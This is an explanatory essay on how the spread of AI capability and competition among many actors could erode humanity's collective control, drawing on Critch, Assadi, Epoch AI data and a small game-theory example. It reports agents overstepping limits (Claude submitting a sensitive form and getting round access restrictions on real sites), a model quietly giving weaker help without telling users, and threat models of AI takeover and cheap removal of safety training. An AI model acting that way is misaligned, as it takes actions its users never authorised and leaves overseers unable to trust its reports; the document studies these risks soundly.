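# The Spread of Steering Capability Among Many AI Systems and the Long-Run Loss of Human Control

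## The argument and what control means

Loss of control is one of the main dangers researchers see in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the best-known version, an AI system escapes the people who run it and nobody can stop it. Humanity may also lose control without such an escape. As capable AI reaches more people, companies and states, each of them may get better at bringing about what it wants, while humanity as a whole gets worse at choosing where it is going.

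Imagine that every firm and every government has an AI system that obeys it completely. Firms that let their systems handle purchasing, hiring and pricing undercut firms that keep human managers, and within a few years most trade is between automated companies. Hardly anyone likes how fast this is happening, including the directors and ministers who are nominally in charge. But if a board tells its AI to slow down, the AI complies and the firm loses customers to a rival. If a government slows its whole economy, investment moves abroad. The change therefore continues at the same pace, even though the systems carry out every instruction.

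Critch and Russell (2023) tell a longer story of this kind in *TASRA*, a classification of society-wide harms from AI. Companies adopt software that assists managers, the managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and firms that insist on keeping people fall behind because they cannot match their automated competitors' prices. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing end up trading mostly with one another, in a "production web" that runs without outside input. For years this looks like good news, because goods get cheaper and most people who lose their jobs leave with generous severance. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, they depend on those companies for their basic needs, and even the best ending involves decades of economic hardship.

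The story is fiction, and part of the trouble in it is ordinary misalignment, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with what their developers or users intend. By the end, board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve humanity or only appease it. The harder question is whether the spread of AI could lead to the same outcome even if every board kept full control of its own systems.

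### Five premises

No single text sets out the general argument. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gave an early version of the worry: unguided evolution could go on producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation and still arrive at a dystopia. Critch and Russell's story supplies several of the steps, and later work on gradual disempowerment (the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation) supplies others. In what follows, "steering capability" means the ability to choose an outcome in the world and bring it about, whether a person, an organisation or an AI system has it. The argument then runs:

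1. Steering capability spreads from a few holders to many.
2. Competition among the holders then sets the outcome.
3. Loyal AI, meaning AI that does what its own user or owner intends, does not let people keep their influence.
4. Institutions stop depending on people, and the loss is hard to reverse.
5. The holders fail to coordinate on stopping or redirecting the process.

Therefore humans lose control over the long run.

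Diffusion and competition alone do not establish that humans will lose control in the long run. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that people like many of the results of competition, and that societies set some of it up on purpose, in markets and elections. His concern is what he calls an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and that almost nobody would have chosen. To show that competition leads to such a future, the argument has to rule out three escapes, since any one of them would defeat it if it worked reliably. People might have their AI systems compete for them and so keep their share of influence. Companies and states might still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have to keep them reasonably content. Or everyone might agree on a limit and enforce it.

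The argument requires all five premises to be true, so doubts about them compound. To take illustrative figures, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of all five at about 33%. A person can therefore find every premise plausible and still expect a different outcome.

### What it is to be in control

Existing definitions of loss of control are little help with the obedient-AI case. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed a range of definitions and found no agreed meaning, though the definitions generally describe humans losing the ability to manage, direct or intervene in the operation of AI systems. In the obedient-AI case, everyone still has that ability with their own system.

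*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that fits better. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens every day regardless. The paper distinguishes the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it, and represents control as a function, f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s and returns yes or no. An entity controls a particular goal if the function returns yes for some system available to it. An entity can therefore control one goal and not another, so the question "who has control?" is incomplete without a named goal.

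Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control and apply them to individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole. The requirements are hardest to apply to humanity because it has no central authority.

An entity must first be able to set goals, and to drop or replace them later. Humanity's goals mostly emerge from billions of people and countless institutions arguing, trading and imitating one another. The nearest things to explicit goals are treaties and lists such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) objects that wars and trade disputes show humanity is not a coherent decision-maker with one set of goals, so its "best interests" are not well defined. This is a fair objection to many imprecise claims about what humanity wants, but the argument doesn't require shared values, only that there are some outcomes that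 nearly everyone would reject. Assadi builds this into his definition by counting a future as chosen if it falls within the range of compromises that the dominant actors could have reached by bargaining.

Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Humanity has clearly managed this at least once, without a world government. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain industrial gases, the CFCs, damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production, and the ozone layer has been gradually recovering. That 14-year response was fast enough for the ozone layer but might be too slow for an economy that automated firms can reorganise in months.

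The next requirement is requisite variety, a term from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. It means having enough different responses, strong and quick enough, to deal with whatever happens in the environment. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will fail however powerful the boiler is. Humanity's variety has come largely from having many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. Chin and colleagues worry that AI is reducing this variety, since by late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for language models that businesses access through a programming interface. Many organisations can have steering capability and still all make the same mistake at the same time if they rely on the same few models.

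Finally, the goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole, at least where they meet. A delivery company uses routes and bonuses to ensure that a driver who pursues his own pay also gets the parcels delivered. Of all the requirements, this one fails most plainly in the obedient-AI world. Each firm wants to keep its customers, and although everyone wants the change to slow down, nobody directs and rewards the firms the way the delivery company does its drivers.

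Humanity could lose collective steering, which is its ability to choose an overall direction through institutions and agreements, and to change it later. This ability is partial and fairly recent. The objection that humanity never had control, and so cannot lose it, is about right for much of history. Nobody chose the spread of farming, for instance. But the ozone case shows that humanity can now steer collectively in some areas, for some goals.

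### Gaining control singly and losing it together

Under this definition, individuals can each have control over their own goals while the group lacks control over its shared ones. Suppose one goal is for a firm to fill its orders more cheaply, and another is for automation to go no faster than most people accept. Better AI can give every firm in the world control over the first goal where it had none before. It may also remove control over the second, because a large enough set of faster firms is harder for any regulator or treaty to keep up with.

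Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off that helps to explain this. Giving the parts of a system more capacity often makes their goals harder to align, and enforcing alignment usually reduces that capacity. One actor's new capacity also disturbs everyone else's environment. Scientific publishing already shows a mild form of the problem. AI benefits individual authors by letting them produce papers with far less effort, but the resulting flood of weak papers has overwhelmed the people who screen them. Courts face a similar problem with fabricated evidence, which is much easier to generate than to check. These losses look reversible, and at least one large archive of papers has already tightened its rules. The mechanism is real, but these examples provide little evidence about whether a loss on the scale of civilisation would be permanent.

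Speed makes the problem worse. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask what would happen if, in ten years, half of all humans could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly. Or the industries that sped up most might be the polluting ones, and the upheaval might set off a scramble for political and economic power. The scenario involves no machines, disobedient or otherwise. Critch and Krueger do not claim to know which outcome would follow, and they also set out an optimistic view in which people with powerful AI coordinate by ordinary means, as they did over the ozone layer and the protocols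 that run the internet.

The definition of control cannot settle the matter, because Chin and colleagues leave strategic interaction between entities to further work. They do note that control is not always zero-sum and that several entities can lose it at once. The lack of a winner is therefore no reassurance, because humanity can fail to get something it wants without anyone else getting it instead.

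### Who is doing the steering

In the obedient-AI world, boards and ministers use AI systems to steer towards their own goals. AI systems might also steer on their own behalf. Chin and colleagues count an AI as an entity in its own right once its behaviour is goal-directed enough, and they leave open whether it is conscious.

The line between the two is easy to cross without noticing. A company's directors might keep the strategic goal, "stay profitable", and let their AI set every goal below it: which markets to enter, whom to hire, what to charge. The directors would still formally be in charge, but they may be approving plans that they have no way to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance. It distinguishes this from active loss of control, in which AI systems act to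 undermine human control, and its chapter on the subject deals with the active kind. Competition can also push people across the line. The 2025 edition observes that companies and governments may delegate more than they would otherwise choose in order to stay ahead of rivals. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes the stronger claim that they will hand over control "because they cannot afford not to".

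The distinction matters because the remedies differ. While people steer through loyal AI, a binding agreement among those people would be enough, because the AI would comply. Once AI systems steer for themselves, such an agreement might change nothing. Critch and Krueger call AI "prepotent" if it would transform the world in a way that humans could not stop even if they all suddenly agreed to. They also describe a possibility in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does. The obedient-AI world resembles that second possibility, though less is at stake. By the end of the production web story, agreement may come too late to help.

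### Taking away the malice

Writers on AI risk call a world unipolar if one actor or AI system holds decisive power, and multipolar if several or many share it. A takeover by a single AI or a seizure of power by a few people who control AI would lead to a unipolar world. Either would be terrible for nearly everyone, but some person or AI would still choose what happens next. The argument here concerns a multipolar world in which no person or AI makes that choice. Critch and Krueger give a reason to expect many holders of power, which they call the multiplicity thesis. They argue that once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI, its makers have reason to sell copies, rivals to reproduce it, and outsiders to demand a share of control.

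Misuse is different again because it requires a bad actor, a person or group that uses AI to cause harm deliberately. It is the danger people usually associate with spreading a technology widely, as in the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future invention would by default devastate civilisation.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), a report from Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. If the world had no malicious people and no AI that disobeyed its owner, misuse and misalignment between an AI and its owner would disappear, but mistakes and structural risks would remain. An obedient AI can still make a mistake because it lacks a fact it needs. Shah and colleagues think that better systems and ordinary safety engineering will take care of most mistakes, and that the most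 likely exceptions are military uses and the invention of dangerous technologies. Structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends, and that result from how society is arranged and how its members interact. One example in the report is a gradual loss of control as AI takes over more political and economic responsibilities.

Removing malicious actors from the thought experiment does not necessarily remove people who seize power, because someone who takes over a country with an army of obedient machines may sincerely believe he is helping everyone. To isolate the multipolar risk, we also have to remove would-be rulers. Indifference is another hard case. Critch and Russell have a separate category for companies that foresee harm to society as a side effect of making a profit and carry on regardless. These companies intend no harm, so they remain in the thought experiment, and they make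 the outcomes described below more likely.

The obedient-AI world does not depend on those either. Its directors are decent people who would rather go slower. Replacing any of them with someone kinder would make little difference, so the change is what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. Research on groups of AI agents makes a similar point. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and one lesson it draws from the remaining risks is "Alignment is Not Enough". *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) also argues that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful collective dynamics.

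The experiment cannot show how likely any of this is. The definition that Shah and colleagues use offers some hope, because it counts a risk as structural only if the risk builds up slowly enough that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract it. The people in the obedient-AI world have that time, but they would also need a way to slow down together, because anyone who slows down alone is put at a disadvantage.

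## How widely the ability to steer has spread

The argument assumes that steering capability is spreading from a few holders to many. Whether this is true depends on whether we count the ability to use an AI system or only the ability to decide what future versions can do. A shopkeeper can use a chatbot to answer customers, but only the company that trained it decides what the next version will be able to do.

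### Four levels of capability

The easiest thing to do with a model is use one that somebody else built and runs. Anyone with an internet connection can do this if their government allows it, so billions of people have access, many of them for free.

Customers use a supplier's model on the supplier's terms. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 would give weaker help with some kinds of AI development without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that customers may not use Claude to build competing models anyway, and that it expected the change to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell them it won't. The share of traffic is small, but the affected users cannot tell whether they are getting the best help the model can give.

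Modifying a model is cheap but takes more skill, and it usually requires open weights, meaning the developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and change. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) puts the cost of stripping the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 at about $200 in server fees. Thousands of companies and a great many hobbyists can modify models, and people have published over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

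The best open models are hard to run at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, roughly forty times what a top gaming card holds. The download is free, but most people would have to rent machines to run it.

Far fewer organisations can train a frontier model, one at or near the best in the world. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. By the end of May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each had models that scored at least 155. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored about 152, and Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had models at about 150. By a generous count, perhaps a dozen companies can get within a year of the frontier.

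Finally, anyone who wants to make a large change needs to run many copies of a model. Suppose two firms have the same model, but one can afford to run twenty copies and the other two million. The first can automate its correspondence, while the second can negotiate with every supplier in its industry and test a thousand product designs at the same time. Anyone with a credit card can rent enough chips to run a few copies, but only the largest technology companies, their biggest customers and some governments can pay for millions.

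### How capability gets out

A new capability usually appears first in a laboratory that has spent a great deal to reach it, and then the price falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price falls because both chips and algorithms improve. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these improvements cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year, at least for images.

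Running a model gets cheaper too. An August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

Methods also spread, sometimes faster than chips. When laboratories found that they could train models to "reason", working through a problem in steps before answering, competitors copied the method within months. A commenter on the forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* mentions a tiny model that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training, but remained terrible at everything else. The leading laboratories now publish much less than before. The same post quotes a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that this secrecy would open a large gap between those laboratories and everyone else.

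A developer that doesn't know how a competitor's model was trained can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which involves sending the model a large number of questions, collecting the answers and training its own model on them. The supplier can ban this but has trouble distinguishing it from heavy use by ordinary customers. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) report that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest the outputs of American models. In April, the White House had already accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*, 2026).

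"Theft" in these documents covers distillation, which copies some of what a model can do without taking its weights. Stealing the weights would be worse for the owner, because the thief would get the whole model. Weights are a file, and AI Frontiers notes that models have often been copied, leaked or stolen.

Releasing weights openly has the same effect, but with the owner's consent. Everyone else can use the model without paying to train it, and Pilz and colleagues stress that the developer cannot undo the release. The spread of capability therefore depends rather heavily on a few companies' willingness to keep releasing their weights.

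### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues explain why falling costs might not make all actors equally capable. Cheaper training has an access effect: more actors can afford a given level of performance. It also has a performance effect: a given budget buys better performance, including for whoever has the biggest budget.

In the paper's notation, p = f(i), where p is the model's performance, i is the money invested in computing power for training, and f is the efficiency with which that money turns into performance. Better chips and algorithms raise f at every level of investment, so both small and large spenders get better performance for the same money.

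A made-up scale shows what this does to the gap. Let a model's score be 10 × log₁₀(dollars spent × efficiency), so that multiplying either one by ten adds ten points. Three actors keep their budgets fixed while efficiency improves:

| Actor and training budget | Efficiency 1 | Efficiency 10 | Efficiency 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, $1 billion | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Company, $100 million | 80 | 90 | 100 |
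| University, $10 million | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Suppose a model needs 90 points to find security holes in software by itself. At the start, only the laboratory has such a model. By the end all three do, and the price has dropped from $1 billion to $10 million. But the laboratory is still 20 points ahead of the university, and only the laboratory has seen what a model can do at 110 points. If the laboratory also multiplies its budget by ten at each stage, its lead grows from 20 points to 40. Pilz and colleagues think this second case is closer to what has happened, because the largest investors have raised their spending faster than everyone else.

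Epoch AI's estimates show both effects. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scored 147 in July 2025. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than an eightieth as many. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and distillation may explain part of the reduction, but it is still a large drop for six months. By then, the best closed models were well ahead of both.

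How much the remaining lead matters depends on the task. Some tasks leave little room for improvement, so followers can catch up completely. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, and a better digit reader is worth almost nothing. A good deal of office work may be similar. In trading or litigation, however, models compete directly against each other, and a slightly better model can win most of the money. An open model might therefore be all a firm needs to answer customers but be of little use in bidding against a competitor with a better model.

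### How far behind the open models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is a rough measure of how long only a new capability's developers have it. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how far back it had to go to find a time when the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to have a strictly higher score. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

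Epoch thinks four months may underestimate how far open models lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* checked this with 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

Governments have examined the gap between open and closed models most closely in cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model it tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026, trailed by four to seven months. Its earlier internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six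 to seven months behind.

Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that closed frontier models are about six months ahead of open-weight models, have been for several years, and will probably stay that far ahead. That lead is longer than Epoch's headline number and shorter than private benchmarks suggest. Six months holds up well as a single figure for late 2026, and the widening gap Aschenbrenner predicted has not appeared.

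The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China dispute the six-month figure for cybersecurity. They cite a model from GLM's maker that, according to an American developer, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month gap does little to refute the six-month figure. It is more worrying that holding back a capability considered too dangerous delayed its spread by less than half a year.

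How much a six-month lag matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. In the table above, the company always reaches the laboratory's old score one stage later. Six months is a quarter of a stage if each stage takes two years, but six stages if each takes a month. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* criticises the AI 2027 scenario for leaving out open models. In the discussion under it, one of the scenario's writers argues that a one-year lag would mean irrelevance during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI. The poster replies that nobody has properly defended this claim, and asks why a model that was terrifying in 2028 should be harmless in 2029 once the public has it. They are partly talking about different things, because an old model can still be used to harm people long after it has stopped giving its owner any influence over events.

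The open models look less far behind in ordinary commercial use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for. They say nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

### Chinese models in American companies

The two House committees published their report in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation into who uses Chinese open models in the United States, with three companies as case studies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on each. Anysphere built the flagship model of its Cursor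 coding tool on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only because an independent developer recognised it.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how far the models have spread, and so are product names. As the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China point out, a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies then use. Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the committee chairmen are arguing for new restrictions. Still, these cases are good evidence that modification is now too widespread for anyone to keep a list.

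The chairmen see a growing dependence on Beijing, comparable to American carriers' reliance on Huawei equipment that they later had to remove, but the details are more mixed. DoorDash expected to need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. A company that runs a downloaded copy on its own servers can also keep using it whatever the developer later decides, unlike an ordinary subscriber to a closed model.

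Access to the next version is less certain. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb would keep its current version of Qwen but would not get the more advanced models that followed.

Alexander argues more generally in Astral Codex Ten that people with open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it". He and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a model could be "their own frontier lab". Taken literally, his claim about open weights is too strong, since Anysphere did improve Moonshot's model for coding. But Anysphere needed Moonshot to make the base model, and this kind of further training does not enable Anysphere to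 produce the next base model.

### Chips, data centres and models nobody else has seen

Training the next frontier model takes many more chips than most countries have. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, credits their open ecosystem for this in a report covered by The News, but also describes their shortage of computing power as significant. If chips constrain a state with China's resources, a university or a medium-sized country has little hope of training at the frontier.

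Chips matter at least as much after training. Meta told investors in October that it was building enough capacity to serve over a billion people within a few years, as Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Hardly anyone else could run a model on that scale, even if Meta published the weights. Large suppliers can also turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Pilz and colleagues mention network effects and economies of scale, which could keep customers with the leader even after its models are no longer better. Chin and colleagues estimate that three companies supply most of the business market for language models, and these companies may already benefit from both.

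Epoch AI warns that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so comparisons of published models understate their lead. This could become the most important kind of concentration, because a laboratory that uses an unreleased model to design its successor benefits from it months before its customers do, and before anyone can distil it.

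### Handing tasks to agents

People mostly asked early chatbots for text and then decided what to do with it. An agent acts for its user directly, by browsing, buying or sending messages. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals", which means it may act without waiting for a request.

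Over 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's AI agent in the first month and a half, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). About a quarter of them use it on any given day. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presents this as putting a very capable agent in everyone's hands. OpenAI has a competing agent called Dots.

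Muse gives millions of people a new way to get things done, although so far they mostly use it for errands. But Meta runs all of these agents and can change how they behave with a single update. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. An agent that earns its maker money on some purchases has a conflict of interest, and its user may struggle to notice if it stops being loyal.

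Agents can also go beyond their instructions without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on the real internet that nobody had asked for. For example, it submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone and got round restrictions on what it could access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the security incidents it had reported over the summer. When it assessed those earlier incidents, Anthropic found a tendency to disregard evidence that the internet was real and recklessness in pursuing narrow tasks.

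The October cases mostly involved ordinary work. According to a summary by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, Claude typically found it could not finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but users give vague instructions every day. We cannot tell from a list of incidents how often a typical agent does this. The incidents also don't show AI systems pursuing ends of their own, since Claude was trying to finish the work it had. They do show that the perfectly obedient AI of the thought experiment is still an idealisation, since people who delegate a goal also delegate choices about means, including some they would have refused if asked.

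### Which kinds of steering have spread

The ability to get ordinary things done with AI has spread very widely, and companies that download open models can keep it whatever their suppliers do. The ability to beat a well-equipped rival has spread much less, because it requires the newest model and enough chips to run it. Perhaps a dozen companies, and the governments with power over them, still decide what AI will be able to do next year.

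The premise, as stated, is about half true. The false half weakens the argument less than one might expect, because competition can leave no one in control of the outcome even without millions of competitors. Four or five laboratories that each fear falling behind may be enough. Concentration would defeat the premise only if one laboratory got so far ahead that it could ignore the others, and the close scores at the top of Epoch's index give no sign of such a lead yet.

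## How competition can produce an outcome nobody chose

The argument's second premise is that competition among the holders of AI determines the outcome. A few competitors can produce an outcome none of them wants, even if all of them are decent and well informed. The mechanism is easiest to see in a game small enough to work out by hand.

### Ten companies and one decision

Suppose ten companies each decide whether to show restraint, for example by keeping human managers in charge of important decisions. Restraint makes a company slower than its rivals, which lowers its payoff by 3. It also makes the economy easier for people to steer, which raises the payoff of all ten companies by 1 each. If k companies show restraint, each of them gets k − 3 and each of the others gets k.

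| Companies showing restraint | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 63 |
| 10 | 7 | – | 70 |

Suppose ten companies each decide whether to show restraint. A company that does so lowers its own payoff by 3 but raises the payoff of all ten companies, including itself, by 1. A company that shows restraint alone therefore ends up 2 worse off, so none of them does it and all ten get 0. If they all showed restraint, each would get 7.

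The companies could benefit from restraint without all ten taking part. Any four that restrained themselves together would get 1 each, which beats 0. But each of the four could do better still by leaving, since it would save 3 and lose only the 1 that its own restraint was worth to it, raising its payoff from 1 to 3. The three that stayed would be back at 0, and each would have the same reason to leave. The temptation is just as strong when all ten cooperate, because the first to leave goes from 7 to 9.

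None of the ten companies in this game is malicious or confused, and all of them would vote for a rule that bound everyone. Obedient AI doesn't help, because if a company asked its AI for the most profitable option, the AI would correctly answer that the company should let the others restrain themselves and not do so itself.

The game assumes that the companies decide only once. If they meet repeatedly, each can show restraint as long as everyone did so last time. A company that cheats then gets 9 instead of 7 for one round, and 0 in every later round. If p is the chance of another round each time, restraint is worth 7/(1 − p) on average and cheating is worth 9, so cheating is better only when p is below 2/9, or about 22%. Most businesses expect to be around next year, so repeated play could sustain restraint, but only if the others notice cheating quickly and the cheat can't gain a lasting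 lead. Both conditions look doubtful for AI. A laboratory can use an unreleased model for months without its rivals knowing, and a firm that automates first may win customers permanently.

A fine of more than 2 on every company that refuses restraint would also work, if someone could collect it from all ten.

### Farmers and foragers

The ten companies are in a small version of what Assadi calls an evolutionary future. To meet his definition, the outcome must be very different, and lastingly so, from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, if they had been able to choose. The outcome can be good or bad.

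Assadi describes two ways competition could produce an outcome nobody chose. Technology might stop improving, and the practices that were winning at that point could then remain dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what the actors want. Even if a later generation got the chance to stop competing and choose, competition would already have shaped its preferences. For instance, if digital minds did most of the world's work, the ones that cared most about work might get copied most often, until hardly any cared about much else.

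Assadi's historical case is the rise of agriculture. Farming yields more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people. When the two fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the foragers they replaced. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi argues that it was not really a mistake, because nobody decided on it.

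Farming spread in a slightly different way from the game. In the game, the ten companies choose based on their payoffs. No forager had to choose anything, because bands that farmed grew and bands that didn't were pushed off their land. Competition can therefore bring about change by replacing people who refuse to go along, as well as by persuading them. A firm that keeps its human managers on principle may have no influence on the outcome, because it may go out of business.

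Nobody can have chosen farming for humanity, because Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across a continent, let alone the world. But the definition asks whether almost no one *would have* chosen it, and the evidence for that is thin. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi admits that there are no memoirs by people explaining that they never wanted to become farmers. He calls the story a plausible big-picture account. We can learn from skeletons that farmers were sicker, but not how foragers would have weighed sickness against a store of grain or a larger family.

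In the same interview, Assadi says the preferences that count are the ones people held beforehand, since whoever is around afterwards will probably think things are reasonable as they are. By that standard, a future can be evolutionary even if its inhabitants are delighted with it. The people beforehand also could not have known what they were choosing. A forager who understood that farming would lead to famine and serfdom, and eventually to antibiotics, might have accepted or rejected it.

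The agricultural case is therefore good evidence that competition can transform human life without anyone deciding that it should, but weak evidence that people would have voted against the result. The first point matters more for an argument about control, because under the definition Chin and colleagues use, people who got what they wanted by luck were not in control of the outcome.

A better objection is that modern societies often ignore competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and they could probably grow faster with more of it. Old constitutions and religions have kept features that provide no obvious advantage. Assadi accepts this and offers two reasons why it might not last. Economies have been growing faster than populations, which leaves people with a surplus to spend on things that don't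 help them compete. Technology has also been changing too quickly for competition to eliminate the practices that are inefficient at any one stage.

AI could weaken one of these reasons and strengthen the other. If digital workers are cheap to copy, their numbers could catch up with economic growth very quickly, and the surplus per worker would vanish. But if AI speeds up technological change, competition would have even less time to eliminate anything, unless firms run by AI also rise and fall faster than firms do now. Assadi does not claim to know which effect would be larger. He thinks that a world government, strong coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future, and he finds it hard to see what else would.

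### The walk to the restaurant

Agriculture would have spread no matter which tribe adopted it first, so it fits Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) is the forum post that introduced the term. It explains the idea with the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant, and it contains an earlier version of the production web story.

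The group's walk to the restaurant is robust because if one walker stops to look at something, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic, since the person at the front, who chooses the route, may change several times without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wanted to keep one particular friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

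A robust process usually has a control loop that corrects departures from it, such as the walkers' wish to eat together or competitive pressure in the production web. Critch tells the production web story in four versions, changing who does what each time.

In one version, software replaces managers first and engineers later. Banks are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Courts don't stop them either, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers and the companies keep making everything cheaper. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, but the rest of the story can stay the same.

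In the version where institutions resist, some banks automate and keep pace with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But a few countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or fall behind. When people finally ask for a shutdown, it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

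The fastest version takes about two years. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its new currency, and other developers use it to build organisations that run themselves. Dozens of these exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. By the end of the first year, robots are building 100,000 free houses a day. Governments are slow to act because hardly anyone objects to the free houses.

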